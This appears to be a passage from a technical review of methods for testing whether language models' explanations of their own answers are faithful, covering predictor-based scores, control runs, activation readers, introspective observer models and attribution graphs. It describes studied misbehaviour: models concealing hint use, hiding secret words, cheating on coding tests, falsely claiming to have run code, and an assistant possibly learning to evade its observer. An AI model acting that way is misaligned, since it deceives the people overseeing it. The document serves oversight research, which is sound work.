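Even with the best explanations, almost two thirds of the errors remained. Some were unavoidable, because a solver that answers partly at random can't be predicted perfectly. To find the limit, the researchers ran two solvers many times on each question. A predictor that always guessed the solver's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG for both solvers was about 35%.

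Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but not among the proprietary ones. For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave predictors the trace instead of the explanation. The explanations helped more, although the traces were over five times as long. This is some support for using a separate account, since a reader may get more from a short explanation than from the full working.

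NSG varied widely between tasks. It averaged 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened for roughly 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the solver. In one driving dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Each model answered each question only once, so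 either switch could have happened by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for both.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. It reversed the prediction when the woman was instead Black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because it is hard to describe how relevant features affect a prediction, not because the model is trying to hide bias. Their definition of a misleading explanation may also exaggerate the problem, because it includes cases where no predictor would have been right without the explanation.

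### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it is not true of the solver. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. That model was explaining its own answer, so its text contained no information about the solver.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having worked there for less than three years, and Sonnet 4.5 on her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the paired record, the employee had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted a departure. All five predictors correctly forecast both models' answers for the paired record when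 given each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

Most differences were much smaller. A model's own explanations gave a higher NSG than borrowed ones in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to their own reasons. But borrowed explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the score seems to come from reasons that many models share, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. An explainer could get a respectable NSG knowing only the question and the solver's answer, so a tester should always report what a borrowed account scores on the same questions.

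### How far away the new questions should be

One sample exchange that Chen and colleagues used to instruct their language models is about a bee hummingbird. A model explains that the bird can't balance a pea on a scale because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected prediction is yes, because a bill also weighs about a gram.

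Mayne and colleagues object that this mainly tests the solver's knowledge of dollar bills. Suppose the solver compares weights, as the account describes, but uses a tenth of a gram as the weight of a bill. It will answer no, and the test will count a true account as a failure. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this problem and told their annotators to fill gaps in an explanation with ordinary human knowledge, because checking the model's information about each new object would take too long. Mayne and colleagues instead keep the new question close to the old one, so that the account contains most of the information the predictor needs.

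The distance affects the score considerably. The NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell when the maximum distance rose from one changed feature to three, and fell again at five. Scores for two explainers are therefore comparable only if the tester used the same distance for both. Very small changes cause a different problem, because the predictor may do well without the explainer's account.

Results also depend on how the follow-up question changes the original. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of writing follow-up questions, including having a language model invent them, adding a fact, and changing a word such as "all" to "some". Without explanations, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to 82% of the questions with a changed quantity word but only 36% of those that reversed an assumption in the original question. A tester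 could therefore make the same explainer look better or worse by choosing different follow-ups.

The best choice of test questions depends on how readers will use the account. If reviewers will rely on it for exam questions that sometimes contain a misleading note, the test should include questions with misleading notes in a realistic proportion. The tester should also report results for each kind of question separately, as in the exam table, because an overall score depends on the mix of questions.

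### Who should make the predictions

Explanations help a strong predictor less. In the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% when it received explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Normalizing reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, since the NSG is 34% with Qwen and 23% with Gemini.

Much of the weaker predictors' gain came from correcting a bias toward predicting that the solver's answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. An account could raise the score just by making the original answer seem unlikely to change. But the five predictors largely agreed on how to rank the 18 solvers, so comparisons between explainers are more reliable than any single score.

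People may benefit much less than models do. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of 5%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing each question a second time, but a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy is a bad sign for oversight.

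The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, volunteers gave up a correct guess because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous.

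In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human result because the models could apparently decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. If people will read the accounts, a tester should therefore use human predictors for at least a sample of them.

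### Accounts built from measurements

An account doesn't have to come from a model that describes its own reasoning. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, built some of theirs from an input intervention. They found which part of a passage most influenced a question-answering model's answer, and put it into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They compared these with explanations that the models wrote themselves. GPT-5 mini then predicted how each of three small open models would answer another question about the same passage. The gains, in percentage points of exactly matching answers, were as follows:

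| Kind of account | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Measured evidence rewritten in fluent prose by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A plain template that quoted a sentence was more useful for predicting the solver than either fluent prose or the models' own after-the-fact explanations. This result is encouraging for explainers that work from measurements, but it comes from one kind of task and one main predictor.

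The reasoning written before the answer probably scored highest partly because it leaked answers to the new questions. In one example, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage contains nothing about an Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question is when that office was founded, so the reasoning practically answers it. One model's reasoning also helped to predict the others. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. As with the borrowed explanations, most of the benefit came from information about the task rather than about the particular solver.

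### Good predictions from a rule of thumb

Mayne and colleagues compare a model's explanation to methods such as LIME, which fit a simple formula to a complicated model's outputs near one input. The formula can predict those outputs well even if the model computes them very differently. Similarly, a prose account can predict a solver's outputs without matching its computation. For example, the statement that the adding solver returns the sum of its three numbers predicts the output without describing how the solver computes it.

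Suppose another solver doesn't count ions and has only memorized that road crews prefer calcium chloride to table salt in very cold weather. An explainer that has studied the solver's past answers could write that the solver picks the substance that releases the most ions. This rule would predict the solver well on questions about common salts and earn a high NSG, but it would fail on a salt that the solver had never read about. Such a mistaken account is more likely if developers train the explainer to raise the score, since any rule that predicts the solver's answers to the training questions would then be enough.

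A true account can also score badly. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the task required a choice. That may be right, but it doesn't help anyone predict which option the model will pick. To credit such an account, the tester would have to run the solver repeatedly and check whether its choices vary. Chen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a complete list of a model's weights, which is perfectly faithful but which no person could use to predict anything.

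Mayne and colleagues defend the test by arguing that people mainly want explanations to help them make predictions. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. This is reasonable for many users, such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income or a smaller loan would change the decision. Unlike tests that plant hints, this one also works on a solver that ignores every hint.

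The defence is weaker when a reviewer worries about rare or deliberate failures. If a solver follows a hidden instruction on only one question in 1,000, omitting that instruction from the account would barely lower the account's score. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures average performance and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether results from ordinary questions carry over to models with an incentive to misreport their reasoning. A high NSG therefore justifies relying on the account for questions like those in the test, with about the same error rate as the predictor had when using the account. It is only weak evidence that the solver carried out any particular step the account describes.

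## Checking whether the explainer draws on the solver

An account can help a reader predict what the solver will do even if the model that wrote it had no access to the solver, as Mayne and colleagues found with borrowed explanations. For example, an explainer that knows chemistry could write that calcium chloride releases three ions even if the solver never counted ions and just followed the professor.

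### Three control runs

To measure how much of a score comes from reading the solver, the tester first scores the explainer in its normal setup. They then rerun it on the same questions and change only its evidence about the solver:

1. Remove the trace or activations, leaving the question and the answer.
2. Replace them with those of another solver that gave the same answer.
3. Replace them with those of the same solver on another question.

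Whatever score survives was not read from this solver's work on this question.

Suppose the tester has 200 exam questions with a professor's note, and has already deleted each note to learn whether the solver's answer depended on it. It did on 100 of them. An account is right if it credits the note on those 100 questions and not on the others. (These figures are invented.)

| Evidence given to the explainer | Accounts that are right |
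|---|---|
| The solver's own trace | 156 (78%) |
| No trace | 132 (66%) |
| Another solver's trace, same answer | 128 (64%) |
| The solver's trace on a similar question | 130 (65%) |

Reading the trace accounts for 12 of the 28 points by which the explainer beats a coin toss in the top row. The explainer gets the other 16 without any trace, perhaps because it can guess which questions are hard enough for the solver to need the note. If reading the trace turned 40 wrong accounts into right ones and 16 right ones into wrong ones, the 95% interval for the 12-point gain is about 5 to 19 points.

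Each control has a weakness. An explainer may do badly without a trace only because it was not trained on such prompts, so a cleaner control is to train a second explainer without traces. Swapping in another solver's trace keeps the prompt normal, but the swap is informative only if the two solvers reached the answer in different ways. An explainer that uses the substituted trace will then describe the other solver, so the tester should also score the account against that solver and expect a high score. Swapping in the same solver's trace from another question separates facts about one answer from facts about the solver in general, since a habit such as always deferring to professors may show in any of the solver's traces.

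The explainer may also make poor use of the question, which would make the score without access too low. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel therefore trained simple classifiers on the input alone in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which re-examines an experiment where models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels computed from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the word embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before it computes anything, did as well as the models or better. This weakens what had looked like evidence that models can detect their internal states. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

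An even simpler baseline uses only overall frequencies. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, point out that if edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, a predictor that always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time. They give credit only for accuracy above this baseline.

### Descriptions that need no activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) applies the removal control to two methods of turning activations into text. Patchscopes inserts one of the solver's activations into a second model while that model completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about a whole layer of activations. In the main experiments, the second model was a copy of the solver, either Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B.

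Earlier studies tested methods such as LIT and Patchscopes on six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The explainer had to answer from the solver's activations. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the same model the solver's input text instead. Llama got 64% right from the text, the same as with LIT and far more than with Patchscopes (38%). Ministral got 68% from the text, 61% with LIT and 27% with Patchscopes. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that a method reveals anything about the solver.

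The activations also contain much of the input text. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from a layer of activations, and an ordinary Llama that saw only the reconstruction answered about as well on average as LIT did. An accurate description drawn from the activations can therefore contain only what a reviewer could find in the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) names this problem as one reason such methods are hard to evaluate.

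A more demanding test uses facts that the solver knows and the describing model doesn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned solvers on biographies of fictional people, then asked describing models without that training about each person's attributes, such as country and favorite food. When the attributes fitted the names, LIT with Llama gave the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they made up both the names and the attributes. The describing models were evidently guessing from the names, because even when they received activations from the solver trained on the shuffled attributes, their answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than the shuffled ones.

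The researchers also reversed the test by training the describing model, but not the solver, on the made-up facts. A faithful description would have included none of them, but LIT gave the planted attribute in 12% to 45% of cases. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the 12% but probably not the 45%. An explainer of exam answers would make the same mistake if it attributed to the solver a chemical fact that only the explainer had learned.

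Activation readers can do better than this. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer more varied questions about activations, using only unmodified solvers. They then tested these activation oracles on fine-tuned copies of the solvers that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

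Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a mismatch control. They made three copies of each of four models, each copy with a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and gave all three the same text, which contained none of these words. A reader trained only on the original model described the activations at every word position. Its descriptions included the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The descriptions still omitted the copy's word at most positions, so the absence of something from a description is weak evidence that the solver doesn't represent it.

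### Training a copy of the solver to explain it

The experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compare a copy of the solver with other models as explainers. The researchers fine-tuned each explainer on three tasks and left the solver itself unchanged:

- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a vector from the solver's activations and describes the inputs that produce it, such as "city names".
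- **Patching outcomes.** The explainer predicts whether replacing some of the solver's activations would change its answer, and to what. For example, activations from a run on "Rome" might change the answer about Paris from France to Italy.
- **Input ablations.** The explainer predicts whether the solver's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint, and to what.

For feature descriptions, the solver was Llama-3.1-8B. The training vectors were directions that an automated method had found in the solver's activations and labelled. The harder part of the test used full activations from ordinary text. A separate model read each description and predicted how strongly the vector would respond to each word of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, times 100. The table also lists how similar each explainer's activations are to the solver's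 on the same text.

| Explainer | Similarity to the solver | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the solver) | same model before training | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 21.1 |

The copy explained the solver much better than a model almost nine times its size, but the differences were small on new vectors of the kind used in training. A language model scored those descriptions against the reference labels and gave the copy 76.2, the 70B model 74.1 and Qwen 70.3.

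### Self-access or similar activations

These results could mean that a model has privileged access to its own computation, or just that it is better at interpreting vectors that resemble its own. The table supports the second explanation, because Llama-3-8B is a different model and did as well as the copy. The 70B model's score also depended on how well the solver's vectors were converted for it. Its activations have more dimensions than the solver's, so it needs a learned mapping between the two. It scored 12.6 when that mapping started from random numbers, and 33.8 when the researchers first fitted the mapping to align the two models' activations. Simply looking up the most similar training vector scored 38.9, more than either outside model, so the outside models had not learned to interpret full activations well.

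If an explainer's access depends on its similarity to the solver, better translation of the solver's activations might give a different model most of the same access. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) takes this approach, training only a new adapter for each model whose activations it reads. Li and colleagues had little success with translation. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT scored at most 20% on any of the six question sets.

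Similar vectors are a less plausible explanation for the results on the other two tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the solver, its copy predicted 64.0% of patching outcomes exactly, while Llama predicted 54.1%. For input ablations, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. When Llama was the solver, its copy also did better. But the input-ablation task involves no activations. An explainer that shares the solver's weights can in effect answer the question without the hint and report the result, while an outside model has to learn which questions the solver gets wrong.

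As a removal control for patching, the researchers retrained the copy of Qwen without the activation. Its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and it still beat Llama, which had the activation. Most of the copy's accuracy therefore came from the text and its own weights rather than from the activation it was supposed to explain. When an explainer shares the solver's weights, removing the trace or the activations doesn't remove all of its access to the solver, so the tester also has to compare it with an outside model that has the same evidence and training.

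Such comparisons have given mixed results. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, and found that Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama itself could. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did have an advantage in predicting themselves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better for themselves than for other models.

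The strongest evidence for self-access comes from models whose behavior has changed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model on fixed explanations of its original behavior, which also shifted that behavior. The model's explanations then matched its new behavior better than the old behavior described in its training data. They also matched the new behavior better than did explanations from a second model trained to explain the changed model. Similarity to the original solver can't easily account for this, but the model may be predicting its own answers rather than inspecting how it reaches them.

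### An observer inside the solver

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses shared weights for oversight. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an extra role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. The observer sees the conversation, but the assistant never sees the observer's answers. The observer's main training data were 24,950 questions about how the assistant would respond to a prompt and 24,950 about responses the assistant had written under a hidden instruction. During training, the researchers also pushed the assistant's answers towards the original model's to keep its behavior from drifting.

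They tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior: giving in to a user's opinion, giving false answers to questions with a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tests, falsely claiming to be human or to have run code, and letting an irrelevant bet shift a numerical estimate. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take every pair of one case with the misbehavior and one without it. If *s* is the probability of misbehavior that the observer assigns,

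AUROC = share of pairs in which *s*(with) > *s*(without), with ties counted as half.

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure doesn't depend on how common the misbehavior is or on the reviewer's threshold for raising an alarm.

The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. Two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, reached 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776, and an activation oracle gave 0.796.

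The gap of more than 0.2 overstates the benefit of shared weights. GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model with no training for this task, reached 0.828 from the transcripts alone. The trained outside models did badly even when the transcript was sufficient. On false claims to be human or to have run code, neither exceeded 0.63 at any learning rate tried, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, so lack of access to the assistant's internals can't explain their failure. On false answers to harmful questions, however, Inkling-Small scored 0.851, above the observer's 0.814. Training GLM-5.3 on the observer's data would give a fairer comparison. Until then, the observer's lead of 0.079 over GLM-5.3 is a more cautious estimate of the benefit, and part of that lead may come from training rather than from shared weights.

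The observer's largest gains were on users' opinions and irrelevant bets. Both tests depend on how the assistant would have answered a different prompt, which a model with the same weights can work out by considering its own answer. The paper does not establish whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has only learned to model its behavior. The observer was a close but inexact copy of the assistant it judged, because the transcripts came from the assistant before observer training changed its weights. It scored 0.899 on transcripts from the changed assistant, so an exact match of weights seems to make little difference.

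### Access against independence

Building the explainer from the solver gives it the most access to the solver but makes it less independent. If the solver wrongly treats sodium chloride as releasing three ions, a copy will probably make the same mistake and fail to detect it. If the solver has learned to conceal its use of hints, an explainer that shares its weights may conceal it too. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* acknowledges that misalignment in the assistant could spread to the observer, and advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

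Training an explainer has also changed the solver. After observer training, the assistant's answers had changed enough that only about 70% of the sampled behavior predictions in the training data still held. The assistant also became better at reporting on itself, and its AUROC under direct questioning rose from 0.776 to 0.892. That improvement is welcome, but using a separate explainer was supposed to avoid training the solver. The designer can prevent this by training a copy of the solver and leaving the original's weights unchanged.

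Training an explainer too closely on one solver can also make it miss information in that solver's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained activation oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. On the models that hid their word least strictly, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had learned not to report it, probably because the secret was present in every training example and so never helped to tell one right answer from another.

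An explainer built from an earlier version of the solver is a reasonable compromise. Llama-3-8B read Llama-3.1-8B's activations as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did, and the activation readers that best recovered a model's secret words had been trained on the version that hadn't yet learned them. Such an explainer shares most of the solver's representations but not the behaviors the solver learned in its latest training. It will still share any flaw the earlier version had, so an unrelated model should check a sample of the same cases using the transcripts. Agreement between two models closely related to the solver is weak evidence, since the same error could produce both accounts.

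Swapping in another solver's trace is especially useful when the explainer shares the solver's weights. Such an explainer could ignore the trace and describe its own usual method. Its description would often match what the solver did, but not on runs where the solver did something unusual.

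## Comparing the account with measurements of the solver's internals

An explainer can use the solver's activations and still describe them incorrectly. A tester with access to the solver's weights can check the account against a direct measurement of the activations, called a readout. Agreement between the two is only as informative as the readout itself.

Suppose an account includes the claim that the solver counted three ions for calcium chloride. The ion count could have any of four properties inside the solver:

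- It is encoded if the tester can work it out from the activations.
- It is important if the answer suffers when the tester disables the part of the network that holds it.
- It is movable if the answer shifts when the tester puts other activations in its place.
- It is used if the activations for a different count shift the answer as that count implies, while a similar edit that carries no count doesn't.

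The account is true only if the solver used the count. Eftekharizadeh argues that researchers often treat one of the other properties as proof of use. But a component may be important because the solver can't write any text without it, and an answer may change just because the inserted activations are unlike those the run would normally produce.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains to predict some property from the solver's activations. In the exam case, the tester could run the solver on several hundred questions about dissolved substances, record the activation at one layer just before each answer, and train a probe to predict the ion count. If the probe also works on new substances, that layer encodes the count. But a solver that only follows the professor could encode it too, because a model that has learned chemistry may represent the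 ions in calcium chloride whenever the name appears. Madsen and colleagues make the general point that information a probe can decode may play no part in the model's output.

In Eftekharizadeh's study, two Llama models encoded an expert's choice about equally well, but it affected their answers by different amounts. When the prompt contained an expert's opinion in favor of a wrong option, the 3-billion-parameter model chose that option 64 percentage points more often, and the 1-billion-parameter model 30 points more often. A linear model explained 95% of the change in activations when the expert named a different option in the larger model, and 94% in the smaller one. The fit was best at layer 2, close to the input, where it is easy to read off which option the expert named.

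A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The tester doesn't have to choose a property in advance, so it can reveal something the account omits, such as a feature for expert opinions. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, not features that people can understand. A person or a model has to label each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active. The usual check is whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in other texts, but a label for something that merely accompanies the real trigger can pass. Even a correct label describes only when the feature is active, not what the feature does in the solver's computation.

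### Patching and attribution graphs

Activation patching, the technique behind interchange interventions, tests effects directly. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use a common version with three runs. The clean run has the original input. In the corrupted run, a few replaced words lead to a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation restored from the clean run. If *P* is the probability of the original answer, the effect of that activation is

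effect = *P*(patched) − *P*(corrupted).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" with probability 0.80, and that this probability falls to 0.05 when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". If restoring one activation from the Dallas prompt raises it to 0.50, that activation recovers 0.45 of the 0.75 lost. The activation evidently carries something that favors "Austin", but this could be the city of Dallas, the state of Texas or the word "Austin" itself. Patching in an activation from a prompt about Houston would help to separate the city from the state. To separate the state from its capital, the tester could patch the Dallas activation into a question about the state's largest city and see whether the answer becomes "Houston".

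Patching tests one place at a time, while an attribution graph maps many steps at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the parts of the model that process each word position separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with features of which only a few are active at a time. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
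2. For one prompt, substitute these features for the original parts. Keep the original attention patterns, which determine how information moves between word positions, and add error terms so that the output matches exactly. The result is a replacement model for that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw these contributions as arrows.
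4. Remove the least influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%.
5. Label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or replacing groups of features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

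In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare a model's account of its computation with the computation itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

In the graph, the model reaches 95 by two parallel routes. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". The two results together pick out 95. The account is right that the model combines the 6 and the 9, but the graph contains no carrying step.

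Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 in the last place. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Neither answer rules out carrying, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1. Suppressing the features for either last digit left the rough-size features mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying, because carrying makes the tens depend on the last digits.

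A more decisive test would insert the features for two last digits that add up to less than 10, such as 1 and 2. If the model carries, the answer should fall to 83, because there is nothing to carry. If the routes are parallel, the answer should be 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The account would pass most other tests because its arithmetic is correct, a reader would find it convincing, and it predicts the model's answer to every sum the model gets right.

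### Dallas, Austin and a user's wrong answer

A two-step account of the Dallas question holds up. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it continued with something other than a capital. The California features they swapped in to change the answer to Sacramento came from a run of the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

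The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. An account in which the model first identified the state and then recalled its capital would therefore be true but incomplete.

Another of their cases resembles the professor's note. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out an answer of 4. The trace gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

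Lindsey and colleagues also varied the answer that the user suggested, and the reasoning ended at the suggested answer each time. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, its answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. Changing the input would therefore have revealed the user's influence without a graph. The graph also shows how the suggestion affected the reasoning, which a tester would need to know to judge an account of the individual steps.

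### The limits of a replacement model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output differently from the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement model without error terms predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. Adding error terms makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret those terms.

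Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same edits in the replacement model and in the original. One layer after the edit, the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the editing method holds the early layers at set values, so some changes there agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

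The Dallas swap is strong evidence despite the substitute, because it was the original model that gave the answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld note that a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. They add that testing the original model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the edited features still come from the transcoder.

The absence of a step from the graph is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so in the cosine case it couldn't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer. If the professor's note worked mainly by directing the solver's attention to option B, a graph might not show it, so a tester shouldn't conclude from the lack of a feature for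 the note that it had no influence.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Attribution graphs take a great deal of work for each prompt. A cheaper approach is to measure what the answer depends on, measure what the explanation depends on, and compare the two. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, do this for the words of the input with a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the output when the model sees only the set of words *S*. The contribution of word *j* is

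φⱼ = Σ *w*(*S*) [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over all sets *S* of the other words, with weights *w*(*S*) that add up to 1. There are too many sets to try them all, so the program takes a random sample. It calculates one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation, and the score is high if the two lists have a similar pattern. If the professor's note contributed heavily to the answer but hardly at all to the explanation, the score would be low.

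Parcalabescu and Frank ran their measure and several earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave widely different results for the same models and data. They argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure whether a model is consistent with itself. A faithful explanation should draw on the same parts of the input as the answer, but an explanation that does so may still be unfaithful, because the model could process those parts differently when answering and when explaining.

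Yeo and colleagues try to measure the computation more directly by patching. They measure the effect of restoring each activation, by word position and layer, once for the answer and once for the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between the two tables of effects. They also object that CC-SHAP hides words from the model, which produces inputs unlike any it was trained on. In one task, a 2-billion-parameter model judged which statement was illogical. When the researchers changed a few words so that the answer flipped, Shapley values ranked those words above the rest in only 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for patching. The comparison favors patching, though, because patching measures the effect of exactly the changed words.

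The two scores also disagree about which models explain themselves best. These are the results for common-sense questions with Google's Gemma 2 models, in percent:

| Model | CC-SHAP | Causal Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 62 | 13 |
| 2B, chat version | 74 | 25 |
| 9B | 35 | 18 |
| 9B, chat version | 89 | 39 |
| 27B | 40 | 34 |
| 27B, chat version | 15 | 37 |

The largest chat model ranks last on CC-SHAP and second on Causal Faithfulness. Without a model whose true reasons are known, there is no way to tell from these figures which score is more accurate.

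A more basic weakness of both scores is that they ignore what the explanation means. Generating the sentence "The professor's note had no influence" would probably depend heavily on the note, so a false denial could raise the score. If the explainer is a separate model, a tester can compare contributions word by word when both models read the same question, but comparing layers makes sense only when they have the same structure.

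### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

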